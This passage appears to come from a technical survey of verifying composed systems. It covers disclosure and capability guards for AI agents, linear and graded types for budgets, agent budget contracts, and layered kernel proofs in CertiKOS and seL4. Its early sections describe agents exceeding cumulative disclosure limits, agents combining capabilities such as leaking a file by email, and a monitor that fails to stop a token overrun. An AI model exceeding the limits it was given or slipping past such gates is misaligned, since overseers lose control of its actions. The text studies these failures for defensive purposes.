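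Comparing runs is harder when an agent's behaviour is partly random. An assistant that picks randomly among free slots may offer different ones in two runs without revealing anything. An auditor then has to compare how often each slot appears over many runs, and no finite number of runs can show with certainty whether the assistant reveals anything.

### Failures that memory can cure

Other failures pass every check on single actions but are visible within one run. In a live test by Pandey and colleagues, an agent based on the model Qwen3-30B handled a calendar whose owner had consented to a limited amount of disclosure in total. Each disclosure was permissible, but together they could exceed the limit:

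| Guard | Runs that exceeded the limit |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| Checks each action against the user's intent | 20 of 60 |
| Tracks cumulative disclosure | 0 of 60 |

The difference between the first two results could easily be due to chance. The guard that tracked cumulative disclosure blocked nothing in 120 harmless runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit under any of the three conditions, so how often this failure occurs depends heavily on the model.

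A guard that carries a record from one action to the next can therefore catch some failures that a check on single actions misses. For others, it needs a second run:

| Failure | What the guard needs |
|---|---|
| Two payments overdraw an account | the current balance |
| An agent reads credentials and then emails them | a record of what it has read |
| Small disclosures add up to more than the user allowed | a running total |
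| Separate runs together output every share of a secret | a record that covers all the runs |
| The slot an assistant offers depends on a confidential reason | a matching run with a different reason |

A longer memory may not help with the last failure. In ordinary use a busy slot has only one reason, so the matching run, in which the same slot is busy for a different reason, may never take place. An auditor can produce that run by changing the reason and running the agent again.

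Pandey and colleagues ran such an audit with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found no leak in 80 runs, which puts the leak rate below 3.7 percent with 95 percent confidence. Their first analysis reported a leak, but the software had counted a word in the assistant's replies as one, and the slots offered were the same whatever the reason. These audits need a precise definition of disclosure. The result covers only one model on an artificial task, so it is little evidence of how other agents behave.

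### Capabilities that agents reach only together

Spera's theorem about groups of agents concerns a simpler failure. It states that the union of two safe sets of capabilities can be unsafe. Let A be the set of capabilities an agent holds, and let cl(A) be everything the agent can reach from A by applying the rules for combining capabilities. The set A is safe if cl(A) contains no forbidden capability.

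In the smallest example, the only rule is that u₁, access to a confidential file, and u₂, the ability to send email, together give f, the forbidden ability to leak the file:

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

The failure can occur only if some rule needs more than one capability. If every rule needed only one, anything the two agents could reach together would already be within reach of one of them.

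Spera's figure of 42.6 percent for runs with joint dependencies combines two benchmarks. The share was 47.4 percent on ToolBench, where an automated rule identified the dependencies, and 36.5 percent on TaskBench, where they were already labeled. Many of these dependencies may be harmless, as in Spera's example of a travel agent that needs both a price and a visa check to book a flight.

Spera also proves that a group of agents is unsafe exactly when their combined capabilities include one of the minimal unsafe sets, such as {u₁, u₂}, so a joint check can detect the failure. Software can also calculate cl for the combined set directly, in time proportional to the size of the rules. Either check needs a list of every agent's capabilities and must be repeated when an agent joins or gains a capability.

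A stronger local check also repairs the failure, although Spera claims that better component design cannot. Let I be a set of capabilities that contains nothing forbidden and is closed under the rules, so that cl(I) = I, and let each agent hold only capabilities in I. If A ⊆ I and B ⊆ I, then A ∪ B ⊆ I, so cl(A ∪ B) ⊆ I. The same argument covers any number of agents, and I plays the same role as an invariant that every step preserves.

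So Spera's theorem shows that the original local check was too weak, but does not rule out a better one. Every agent can pass the original check because it cannot reach f alone, even if the agents can reach f together. The stronger check can forbid harmless behavior, as it does for secrecy. In the example, I can be {u₁} or {u₂}, so either no agent may send email or no agent may read the file, even if the agents doing these things would never have worked together.

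Agents in the model never lose a capability by using it, so the model cannot represent failures like that of the two payments, where the first payment uses up money that the second needs.

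## Linear and quantitative types for counting what a sequence uses

A sequence of steps can exceed a limit on total money, time, memory or disclosure even when each step stays within its own limit. Capping each payment at 10 protects an account of 100 against ten payments but not eleven, and if nobody knows the number of payments in advance, no fixed cap above zero is low enough. Failure probabilities add up in a similar way.

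A proof about the total has to track what remains after each step. An intermediate assertion such as "balance ≥ 60" can do this, but someone has to find it and prove it. Type systems can automate part of this work. A type classifies a value, for example as a number or a list, and a compiler rejects programs that use a value in a way its type forbids. Linear and quantitative types also restrict how many times a program may use a value.

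### A logic in which assumptions run out

In ordinary logic, a proof can use an assumption any number of times. Girard's linear logic (1987) removes the two rules that allow this: contraction, which lets a proof use an assumption twice, and weakening, which lets it leave one unused. Without them, a proof must use each assumption exactly once. Linear logic also has a marker, written !, that restores both rules for chosen assumptions.

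Wadler (1993), in *A taste of linear logic*, explains the difference with a shopping trip. Let A mean "I have ten zlotys", B "I have a pizza" and C "I have a cake". Ten zlotys buy either item, so A ⊢ B and A ⊢ C, where ⊢ means that the assumptions on the left yield the conclusion on the right. Linear logic has two versions of "and" for combining these facts:

- A, A ⊢ B ⊗ C: twenty zlotys buy both a pizza and a cake.
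- A ⊢ B & C: ten zlotys buy whichever of the two the customer chooses.

In linear logic, A ⊢ B ⊗ C does not follow from A ⊢ B and A ⊢ C. The step is valid in ordinary logic because contraction merges the two copies of A into one. Combining the certificates for the two payments of 60 in this way would be a mistake, because they justify either payment but not both.

Wadler's *Linear types can change the world!* (1990) brought the idea to programming. A program must use a value of a linear type exactly once, so it can't duplicate or discard the value. This makes it safe to overwrite an array in place, for example, because no other part of the program can still refer to the old version.

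### The account as a linear resource

Let Account n be the type of an account that holds n, and let A ⊸ B be the type of a function that consumes an A and produces a B. A payment of 60 then has this type:

pay60 : Account n ⊸ Account (n − 60), provided that n ≥ 60

*Quantitative Program Reasoning with Graded Modal Types* (Orchard, Liepelt and Eades, 2019) describes Granule, an experimental language whose subtraction function has the same kind of condition. An automatic solver checks the condition wherever a program calls the function.

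The first payment passes the type checker in four steps:

1. The program starts with a : Account 100, meaning that the variable a has type Account 100.
2. For n = 100, the condition is 100 ≥ 60, which is true, so pay60 has type Account 100 ⊸ Account 40.
3. Applying pay60 to a gives a : Account 100 ⊢ pay60 a : Account 40. This uses up a.
4. The program names the result b, so b : Account 40.

The program could attempt the second payment from b or from a. From b, the condition is 40 ≥ 60, which is false. From a, the condition is true, but the program has already used a. The rule for putting two results together makes this precise:

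From Γ₁ ⊢ s : B and Γ₂ ⊢ t : C, infer Γ₁, Γ₂ ⊢ (s, t) : B ⊗ C

Here Γ₁ and Γ₂ list the variables that s and t use, and they must have no linear variable in common. Since pay60 a uses the linear variable a, it cannot appear in both s and t.

The account is safe only because the checker enforces both restrictions. Without the condition on n, the second payment would produce an Account (−20). Without linearity, a program could apply pay60 to the same account a twice, and both calls would type-check because each starts from 100.

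If the opening balance is 150, the first payment changes the account's type from Account 150 to Account 90, and the second changes it to Account 30. Both payments pass, which the original certificates could not show.

The program must also be unable to create accounts itself. Orchard and colleagues show how a function can copy a linear truth value by inspecting it and, if it is True, returning two new Trues. A program with access to the Account constructor could copy an account the same way, so only the trusted code that provides pay60 may have that access.

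### Exactly once or at most once

A program may use a value of an affine type at most once, so affine types restore weakening but not contraction. Utrecht University's lecture slides on linear types describe Rust as having affine types and ownership types. When a Rust program passes an account object to a function, ownership normally moves to that function, and the compiler rejects any later use of the old name. The program may also leave the object unused, in which case Rust discards it.

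Affine types are enough to prevent the overdraft, because it requires using the same money twice. Linear types also catch losses. An affine type system accepts a payment function that takes 60 and drops the remaining 40, but a linear one rejects it. The difference matters for obligations, such as returning a deposit or cancelling an unwanted reservation.

### Grades that add up

Many programs need to use something three or sixty times. Bounded linear logic (1992) replaces the marker ! with numbered markers, so that !₂A is an A that a program may use at most twice. Graded types generalise these numbers to other annotations, called grades. Adding grades combines uses in different parts of a program, and multiplying them accounts for uses inside a part that runs several times.

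Atkey (2018), in *Syntax and Semantics of Quantitative Type Theory*, gives a rule for running one step after another. In a simplified form, it is:

From Γ₁ ⊢ S : I and Γ₂ ⊢ T : B, infer Γ₁ + Γ₂ ⊢ let = S in T : B

Steps that return no information have type I, and "let = S in T" means that S runs first and T second. Γ₁ and Γ₂ list the same variables, Γ₁ with the grades S needs and Γ₂ with the grades T needs, and Γ₁ + Γ₂ adds the two grades for each variable. *Same Coeffect, Different Base* (2026), which connects the two main styles of graded type system, has the same addition in its sequencing rule.

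For the payments, let c be a coin worth 1, with the grade counting how many such coins a step spends:

- First payment: c with grade 60 ⊢ S : I
- Second payment: c with grade 60 ⊢ T : I
- Both: c with grade 60 + 60 = 120 ⊢ let = S in T : I

The account supplies only 100, so it cannot cover the sequence. Dijkstra's weakest precondition for the two payments was also 120, but calculating it required working backwards through the whole sequence. With grades, each payment keeps the same type whatever comes before or after it. A gate can add up the grades as an agent proceeds and refuse the first step that would take the sum above 100.

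Repeated use is counted by multiplication, so making a payment of 60 ten times needs 10 × 60 = 600. Orchard and colleagues give the example of a function that calculates x + y + y. If its caller may use the result three times, the function needs x three times and y six times.

If a step runs only under some condition, its grade can be an interval. Suppose the agent pays 60 for a flight, and then 60 for a hotel only if a room is free. The total is 60..60 + 0..60 = 60..120. The upper end exceeds 100, so the checker rejects the plan, even though it would be safe whenever the hotel is full. In this notation, linear use is 1..1 and affine use is 0..1.

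Grades need not be numbers. Granule also has the grades Private and Public, and defines addition on them so that any value used publicly in one part of a program must be fit for public use. The compiler therefore rejects a program that calculates a public result from a private number, which enforces noninterference.

A type such as Account n mentions the number n. If that mention counted as a use, stating the condition n ≥ 60 would use up n. Atkey's system avoids this by building on Conor McBride's idea of giving mentions in types grade 0. McBride's first version had a bug that made substitution fail, so replacing a variable with a program of the same type could produce something with no valid type. Atkey's version fixes the bug. But according to *A graded dependent type system with a usage-aware semantics (extended version)* (2020), it stops counting uses in the parts of a program that exist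 only for the sake of types. A function there can use an argument that its type marks as unused.

### Paying in advance for expensive steps

Adding up the worst case of each step can exaggerate the total. Suppose an agent pays a fee of 1 for each order it places, and settlement later costs 1 for each order still waiting. A single settlement can cost any amount, but n orders never cost more than 2n altogether. Amortised analysis charges 2 for every order and stores the surplus, called potential, to pay for settlement:

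| Step | Actual fee | Charge | Potential afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| order | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| order | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| order | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| settle | 3 | 0 | 0 |

If Φ is the potential, the charge for a step is its actual fee plus Φ after the step minus Φ before it. In the sum over a whole sequence, all the potentials in between cancel:

total fees = total charges + Φ at the start − Φ at the end

Potential is never negative, so the total fees cannot exceed the total charges plus whatever potential was there at the start.

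Martin Hofmann and Steffen Jost added potential to types in 2003 to predict memory use. As Campbell explains in *Amortised Memory Analysis using the Depth of Data Structures*, their analysis assigns hypothetical amounts of free space to a program's data. For example, a function that copies a list might need one new memory cell for each item. If each item of the original carries potential p and each item of the copy carries q, the function has a valid type when p ≥ q + 1. Copying the copy requires q ≥ 1, so p must be at least 2. Copying a list of n items twice in a row therefore takes at most 2n cells. The potential q links the two steps much as an intermediate assertion would.

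*The Implementation of a Static Prediction of Heap Space Usage* (Jost, 2004) describes how software extracts such inequalities from a program and passes them to a standard solver, so nobody has to work out the potential by hand. Linearity matters here too, because a program that could duplicate a list along with its potential would use the same potential twice. *Static determination of quantitative resource usage for higher-order programs* (Jost, Hammond and colleagues) extends the approach to data with several references and to functions that take other functions as inputs.

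The 2003 analysis finds only bounds that grow in proportion to input size, so it cannot handle a program that stores a result for every pair of items in a list. Researchers have since added polynomial bounds, and *Dependently-Typed AARA* (2026) combines amortised analysis with types that depend on values. Jost's intended application was proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof of its resource bound and the recipient checks the proof. A gate that requires a certificate for each action works similarly.

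### Types that fix the order of operations

Typestate restricts when each use of a resource can happen, which a count alone does not. It lets the resource's type change with its state, so that each operation is available only in certain states. The GHC proposal *Linear Types*, which argued for adding linear types to Haskell, describes the goal as resources that change state only through legal transitions.

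The usual example is file handling. In Granule, opening a file produces a handle, reading a character consumes the handle and returns a new one with the character, and closing consumes the handle without returning another. Orchard and colleagues show a faulty program that opens two files, closes the first, reads from it anyway and never closes the second. The compiler reports that the program uses the first handle twice and discards two others, the handle for the second file and the one returned by the faulty read.

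Session types apply the same idea to a conversation between two programs. A channel's type describes the part of the protocol that remains. An agent booking a flight might have to send the route, receive a price, and then either send a payment and receive a ticket or send a cancellation. The airline's end has the same type with sending and receiving swapped. Sending a payment before the price arrives is a type error. After the agent sends the payment, linearity prevents it from using an old copy of the channel to send the same payment again.

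Wadler's *Propositions as Sessions* (2012) showed that session types correspond to propositions of linear logic, and used this to design a language whose programs cannot deadlock. But such languages exclude races, so they cannot describe two customers competing for the last seat. *Towards Races in Linear Logic* (Kokke, Morris and Wadler, 2019) uses ideas from bounded linear logic to allow some races while still preventing deadlock. *Replicate, Reuse, Repeat* (2022) combines session types with grades to support communication that does not follow the exactly-once pattern.

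### Budgets that agents pass on

An agent that delegates work can divide its budget as it would any other linear resource:

split : Budget m ⊸ Budget k ⊗ Budget (m − k), provided that m ≥ k

The shares always add up to the original amount, however often the agents split their budgets. Each agent can spend its own share without consulting the others or interfering with them. But splitting can prevent safe payments. If two agents each receive 50 from an account of 100, neither can make a payment of 60, although the account could cover one.

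*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) enforces a similar rule with monitoring software instead of types. The paper begins with a team that deployed four research agents in late 2025. Two of the agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill, and the system had no budget that could have stopped them.

An agent contract has seven parts: permitted inputs, required outputs, available tools, a budget for each resource, a time limit, success criteria and stopping conditions. This makes it a different kind of object from an assumption-guarantee pair. When an agent with budget B hands out budgets b₁, …, bₙ, the software requires b₁ + … + bₙ ≤ B for each resource. Agents that receive a budget can delegate parts of it under the same rule. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10 to 15 percent as a reserve and returning unused budget to a common pool, which leaves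 less of it stuck with agents that don't need it.

They tested the system with two of Google's smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite:

| Task | Trials | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and reviewing code | 70 | token budget and at most 3 rounds, against no budget and at most 6 rounds | 3,461 tokens on average instead of 34,606; 52.9 percent solved instead of 60.0 |
| Research by three agents in turn | 50 | budgets against none | budgets handed out never exceeded the total |
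| Logic puzzles | 50 | fast mode against thorough mode | 70 percent solved against 86 |
| Messages for a crisis | 24 | quality threshold and limited rounds, against neither | 23 percent fewer tokens, no significant difference in quality |

The budget alone probably doesn't explain the 90 percent saving on code. It was 50,000 tokens, and agents without a budget averaged fewer than that. The agents with contracts also had half as many rounds and received prompts about their remaining budget. They solved 37 problems instead of 42. The difference was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

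In the research task, the absence of violations applies to the budgets the software assigned, not to the tokens the agents used. One agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it. If the other two agents had received and used the remaining 60,000 tokens of the total budget, the team would have used 116,000 against a limit of 100,000. The conservation rule limits how many tokens agents are allowed to use, so it limits actual use only if each agent stays within its budget.

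The overrun was possible because the monitor learns what a language model call cost only after the call has finished, so it can stop the next call but not the current one. A stricter monitor could set aside each call's maximum cost before the call starts and refund the difference afterwards. The budget would then always hold, provided that the maximum is correct and the monitor allows a call only if the amount spent plus the amount set aside stays within the budget. Ye and Tan regard existing caps on a call's output as only approximate protection against excessive cost, and want model providers to offer token reservations with guaranteed limits.

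### What the count leaves out

Linear types took a long time to reach practical programming, as *Functional Ownership through Fractional Uniqueness* (2023) recounts, and they are still laborious to use. In an example from Spiwack, Kiss and colleagues (2026), a function reads two items from an array and then frees the array's memory. The programmer has to give the array three names, because each read consumes the old array and returns a new one. *Linear Haskell* (Bernardy, Boespflug and colleagues, 2017) made adoption easier by attaching linearity to functions instead of dividing all types into two kinds, so that linear and ordinary code can share libraries. But the *Linear types* page in the manual for GHC, Haskell's main compiler, still labels the feature experimental and warns users to expect bugs.

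A more basic limit is that types count only the resources someone has declared. The type Account n tracks the balance, but not how many emails the agent sends or how much confidential information it discloses. Granule can combine several grades into one and add each separately, so a program can track money and messages together, but a person still has to think of both. The declared amount can also be wrong. If a standing order takes 50 from the account overnight, the value of type Account 100 no longer matches the balance, and the compiler cannot detect the change. The types are reliable only if every withdrawal goes through the typed code, or if the bank sets the money aside.

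Often an amount, such as the price of a hotel room, is not known until the program runs. One solution is a payment function that tests the balance at run time and returns either the reduced account or the original one with a refusal. Linearity is still useful because it prevents the program from paying twice based on a single test of the balance. Another solution is to let types refer to values known only at run time. For example, Granule has a function that takes a number n and builds a list of n copies of a value, and its type specifies that the function uses the value n times, for any n.

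An AI agent that chooses its actions one by one has no finished program for a compiler to check. The types can instead constrain the gate's code. The gate holds the account as a linear value, checks each payment the agent proposes, and replaces the value after each payment it allows. The agent cannot copy the account because only the gate handles it.

Calls to services written without such types are not counted. *Gradual Session Types* (Igarashi, Thiemann and colleagues, 2019) partly addresses this for programs that mix typed and untyped code by adding run-time checks where the two meet. The checks can catch a service that sends messages in the wrong order or of the wrong type. But they cover only the messages, so a payment service that charges the card twice and returns a correct receipt passes every check.

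## Joining separately verified software layers in CertiKOS, DeepSpec and seL4

A payment program calls a library, the library calls the operating system, and the operating system runs on a processor. Engineers write these layers in different languages and verify them with different tools. To join the proofs, they have to show that a proof about the program can use the library's specification in place of its code. Contextual refinement allows this. It means that anything a program can do when it uses a layer's code, it can also do when it uses the layer's specification instead.

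Suppose a module M uses the operations of a lower interface L₁ to provide those of an upper interface L₂. Let P ⊕ M be the program P linked with M, and let P@L be P running on an imaginary machine whose operations behave exactly as L specifies. M contextually refines its specification if, for every program P,

(P ⊕ M)@L₁ ⊑ P@L₂

The symbol ⊑ means that if P never misuses an operation of L₂, the right side can do everything the left side can do. A trace property we prove for P on L₂ therefore also holds when P runs with the real code. Unlike refinement between contracts, which compares two specifications, contextual refinement compares code with a specification inside every program that might use them.

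### How CertiKOS builds a kernel from layers

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. *Deep Specifications and Certified Abstraction Layers* (Gu, Koenig and colleagues, 2015) describes a kernel called mCertiKOS, built as a stack of layers and verified in the proof assistant Coq. Each layer interface consists of an abstract state and a set of operations on that state.

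One layer manages queues of waiting threads. Its C code stores a queue as a linked list, in which each thread's record points to the records before and after it. To remove the first thread, the code has to change several pointers and handle an empty queue and a queue of one separately. In the upper interface, the queue is a plain list such as 3, 5, 2, and removing the first thread returns 3 and leaves 5, 2. Gu and colleagues put another layer between the two that keeps the links but replaces memory addresses with numbered entries. This splits a difficult proof into two easier ones.

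The basic judgement is

L₁ ⊢ M : L₂ via R

In words, M running on L₁ implements L₂, where R relates the states of the two interfaces. For the queue, if the records of threads 3, 5 and 2 are linked in that order in memory, R relates that memory to the list 3, 5, 2. The proof shows that if an operation starts in related states, it ends in related states and returns the same result at both interfaces.

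Gu and colleagues prove this by showing that the code can match every step of the specification. That alone would not rule out other behaviour, but the machine is deterministic, so with the same external inputs the code can behave in only one way, which must be the one the specification describes.

Two rules combine the judgements. Vertical composition stacks one layer on another:

From L₁ ⊢ M : L₂ via R and L₂ ⊢ N : L₃ via S, infer L₁ ⊢ M ⊕ N : L₃ via R∘S

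R∘S relates two states if R and S connect them through some state of L₂. The middle interface L₂ has the same role as the intermediate assertion in Hoare's rule of composition. Horizontal composition puts two modules side by side on the same lower interface:

From L ⊢ M : L₁ via R and L ⊢ N : L₂ via R, infer L ⊢ M ⊕ N : L₁ ⊕ L₂ via R

Both modules must use the same relation R. Suppose one module offers the queue as a list, while another lets programs edit the queue's links directly. Each may be correct alone, but a program that uses both can corrupt the queue. A layer interface therefore also requires its clients to access the data only through its operations.

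The team built four versions of the kernel:

| Version | Difference | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Base kernel | | 9.5 person-months, plus 2 for linking and generating the code |
| Hypervisor | can run Linux as a guest | 1.5 more |
| Ring 0 | can also run trusted programs inside the kernel | 0.5 more |
| Embedded | leaves out virtual memory and user mode | 0.5 more |

The hypervisor version has 37 layers and about 3,000 lines of C and assembly. Its virtualisation code went into nine new layers in the middle of the stack. For the embedded version, the team removed the top 12 layers and did not need new specifications for the operations now at the top.

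The first proof of the seL4 kernel took 11 person-years. Gu and colleagues suggest that its undivided specifications may explain why it took more work than CertiKOS, because dependencies between parts of the kernel led to more complex invariants. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, agrees that effort grows with the square of a specification's size, so splitting a kernel into ten equal modules could at best reduce the work to a tenth. But Heiser argues that a truly minimal kernel can't be split much, because its functions depend heavily on each other. The comparison is also uneven, since seL4 had more than twice as much code and the CertiKOS team could build on an existing verified compiler.

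### Specifications that two proofs share

Gu and colleagues call a specification deep if any two implementations of it behave the same in every program that uses them. Most Hoare triples are not deep. For example, a program can satisfy a triple for calculating factorials by returning the right number or by looping forever. Anyone writing a client that needs the number would have to read the code to check that it returns one.

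DeepSpec, a US research project that included the CertiKOS group, also required specifications to be two-sided. The implementer proves that the code meets the specification, and the client's proof uses the same formal text as a premise. The implementer's proof fails if the specification guarantees more than the code provides, and the client's proof fails if it guarantees less than the client needs. Using the same text in both proofs also prevents the kind of gap that opened between the two payment certificates.

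In a stack of verified layers, the top specification still has no verified client, and the hardware description at the bottom has no verified implementation. People have to read both specifications and judge whether they are right, so it helps if they are short.

### Compiling layers separately

Most of the CertiKOS code is in C, but some has to be in assembly. Switching threads, for example, changes the register used to locate C code's local variables. The team therefore had to join proofs about C to proofs about assembly.

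CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, seemed to provide the link. Its theorem states that a compiled program behaves like its source, but it covers only whole programs that run from start to finish. A kernel layer is a set of functions that other code calls, and the caller may be handwritten assembly. This causes trouble at both ends of a call:

- At the start of a whole program, its global variables determine the contents of memory. A function called midway has to work with whatever memory its caller left.
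- At the end of a whole program, only its result counts. When a function returns, its caller can also see the memory, including storage that the compiler added and the C source never mentions.

Gu and colleagues modified the compiler to create CompCertX and proved its correctness again for single functions. CompCertX uses a "memory injection", which maps each block of memory in the source program to its place in the compiled one and allows the compiled program to have extra blocks. They also built an injection into the relation R between layers, so that R accounts for the mismatch that compilation introduces and the rules for composing layers still apply.

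Under this solution, a function cannot modify local variables that belong to a function in another layer, although ordinary C allows it. The kernel never needs to do this, but Gu and colleagues acknowledge that CompCertX is not a full separate compiler for C.

### Several processors at once

*CertiKOS* (Gu, Shao and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to kernels that run on several processors. An updated account, *Building Certified Concurrent OS Kernels* (Gu, Shao and colleagues, 2019), explains how a proof can still deal with one thread at a time. Each layer keeps a log of events that other threads can see, and replaying the log gives the current state of the shared data. An "environment context" supplies the other threads' events at each point where they might have run. The thread's own code is then an ordinary sequential program, and the proof has to hold for every valid environment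 context.

The conditions that make an environment context valid are rely conditions, so threads compose much as in Jones's parallel rule.

To acquire the kernel's ticket lock, a processor takes a number and waits until the lock's current number matches it. In the lower interface, this produces one event for taking the number and one for each check of the current number. In the upper interface, acquiring the lock is a single event, so proofs about higher layers can ignore the waiting.

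That simplification is sound only if the waiting ends. The proof assumes that every processor gets a turn within n steps and that the lock holder releases the lock within m steps. The waiting loop then runs at most n × m × p times, where p is the number of processors. Processors can safely rely on each other to release the lock because the assumption sets a deadline for doing so.

The first version of this lock passed all its tests but could not be proved correct, because a processor waited only while the displayed number was lower than its own. Once the 32-bit ticket counter wrapped round to 0, a processor with ticket 0 would have taken the lock immediately, even if another processor held it. The team also found that a queue design in a popular operating systems textbook could leave threads asleep forever.

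The finished kernel, mC2, has 6,500 lines of C and assembly. The sequential kernel took two person-years, and adding concurrency took about two more. Gu and colleagues proved that every system call follows its specification and eventually returns. People still have to check some parts by reading them, including 450 lines that specify the system calls and 943 that describe the hardware. The hardware description assumes that all processors see certain operations in a single order. Real x86 processors guarantee less. The team expects the proof to carry over to them but has not shown that it does.

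### The chain of proofs in seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that leaves file systems, networking and even device drivers to ordinary programs. Its proofs form a chain. At the top are the security properties of integrity, confidentiality and availability, which hold for an abstract specification of what the kernel does. An executable specification refines the abstract one, the C code refines the executable one, and the binary code that the processor runs behaves like the C code.

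According to Heiser, the security proofs compose with the refinement proofs, so the security properties also hold for the code. For confidentiality, this does not follow from refinement alone, because refinement can destroy secrecy.

The last link differs from the one in CertiKOS. The seL4 developers compile the kernel with GCC, a large unverified compiler, and a separate tool then proves that the resulting binary has the meaning the earlier proofs gave the C code. This lets developers use an ordinary compiler, but they have to repeat the check for each binary. *The seL4 verification project*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group that created seL4, lists this link for ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V processors.

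The original proof of seL4's 8,500 lines of C code took 200,000 lines, and the collection of proofs has since grown to well over a million. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the verification project, announced on 29 June that it had proved the C code correct for the mixed-criticality version on RISC-V. This version can limit each task's processor time, so that a busy network driver cannot delay a car's brakes. The team is now adapting the proof to 64-bit Arm. On 21 August, Proofcraft completed the confidentiality proof for the standard version on 64-bit Arm, the last security proof planned for that processor type.

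These proofs depend on several assumptions and leave some things out:

- The processor does what its manual says. Overheating, radiation or deliberate tampering can make this false.
- The boot code and the small amount of assembly code are correct.
- The kernel uses only one processor core. In March 2026, the proof for several cores was still in progress.
- Programs may still learn secrets from how long operations take.
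- Devices that access memory directly are outside the proofs, as are debugging interfaces, according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*.

Verifying a kernel doesn't verify the system built on it. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean* that someone who downloads seL4 may not have a verified kernel, since the verification doesn't cover all configurations. Even with a verified kernel, they still need to design and start the system correctly. A program on seL4 can use an object only if it holds a capability for it, a token that gives the program a particular right. If the designer hands out the wrong capabilities, the kernel will enforce the wrong access rights.

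Programs that run on seL4 need their own proofs. Heiser describes LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, in which most components have fewer than 500 lines of code. Early experiments suggest that automated tools can verify these components one at a time, because seL4 lets them interact only through their declared interfaces.

### How partitioning reduces what needs proof

Aircraft designers call this kind of isolation partitioning. In older aircraft, the autopilot and the flight management system had separate computers. A faulty autopilot could send the flight management system bad data, but could not stop it from calculating. Modern aircraft run many functions on shared computers and networks, and partitioning is meant to protect each function as if it still had its own computer.

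Rushby argues that partitioning makes safety proofs more manageable. Components can interfere with each other through unintended pathways, such as when one program overwrites another's memory or floods the network. Partitioning closes these pathways, so engineers need to prove only that components behave correctly on the pathways that remain. It also preserves earlier results when someone adds a component, because the new component can interfere with the others only through connections the designer gave it.

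Partitioning alone is enough only for requirements that information not flow from one place to another. In Rushby's example, a system passes secret data through a sanitizer, which removes sensitive details before releasing the rest. Partitioning ensures that nothing bypasses the sanitizer, but someone still has to prove that the sanitizer removes the right details. Similarly, partitioning can force every payment from an AI agent to a bank through a gate, but it would not stop the two payments of 60, because both would go through the gate.

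The configuration is another thing to get right. For a modern aircraft, the description of which component may use what runs to many megabytes.

### Where verified systems failed

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research systems with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet and Verdi keep several servers in agreement about a sequence of commands. Chapar stores data on several servers and ensures that nobody sees an effect, such as a reply, without being able to see its cause. The researchers found 16 bugs:

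| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 2 | a check in a test program that could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | a build tool that accepted every program after the prover crashed |
| Unverified connecting code | 11 | a server that deleted its old backup before saving the new one |
| The verified protocols | 0 | |

The connecting code links a verified program to the network, the disk and the rest of the operating system. Chapar's proof assumed a network that delivers every message once, but its connecting code used UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. Because this environment did not satisfy the contract's assumption, a duplicated old update could overwrite a newer one.

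Nine of the 11 bugs in this group made servers crash or hang. The proofs for Verdi and Chapar covered only safety properties, which a stopped server does not violate. One of these crashes came from code that a tool had generated from a verified program. The proof assumed unlimited memory, but the program ran out of stack space when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind.

The other specification bug shows why DeepSpec wanted specifications to have clients. IronFleet's code executed each command exactly once, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable duplicate protection, and the altered program still passed verification. They then combined the specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single command could take the counter to any value. A verified client that needed an exact count would have exposed the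 omission. IronFleet's developers disputed that this was a bug. They had known about the omission and thought the program using their library could remove duplicates itself.

Tests of compilers had similar results. Fonseca and colleagues cite a study by Yang and others that found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 11 in CompCert. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* quotes the study's finding that every compiler except CompCert had bugs in its middle stages, which transform and optimise the program. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in the study for which the testing tool could not find a case of wrong code.

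seL4 has had failures at its boundary too. In July 2026, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) reported a critical flaw that let a program with enough capabilities crash the kernel on 32-bit Arm processors. The flaw was in every earlier release and also affected verified configurations, because the proofs had assumed that the code for managing the processor's cache was correct. A less serious flaw in the code that switches between threads could let one thread overwrite a register value belonging to another. The proofs had assumed that this code was correct as well.

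The seL4 team, unlike Ariane 5's engineers, had written down its assumptions, but two of them were false. A written list still helps people know where to look for problems. For version 17.0.0, the team audited code that the proofs do not cover in verified configurations. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* thanks Anthropic for reporting a number of the problems the developers fixed.

### Whether these bugs count against verification

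None of these bugs contradicts a theorem. Chapar's developers replied, correctly, that their guarantee holds if the network behaves as their model requires, but this doesn't help a user whose network duplicates messages. The bugs are good evidence that a verified core doesn't make a whole system correct.

The results are also evidence that verification works on the parts it covers. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and searched for protocol bugs, but found none in the verified systems. Users and developers had reported 12 such bugs in one year across four widely used unverified systems, with at least one in each. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. A verified component fails only if its programmers make a mistake in the code and a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, hides it. However, the study covered only three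 research prototypes, and they warn against comparing total bug counts because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users.

The connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools that contained the bugs typically had a few hundred lines, far fewer than the operating system and the verifier beneath them. Verified communication code would have prevented five of the 11 bugs in the connecting code, and tests that Fonseca and colleagues wrote for these parts can detect 13 of the 16 bugs overall.

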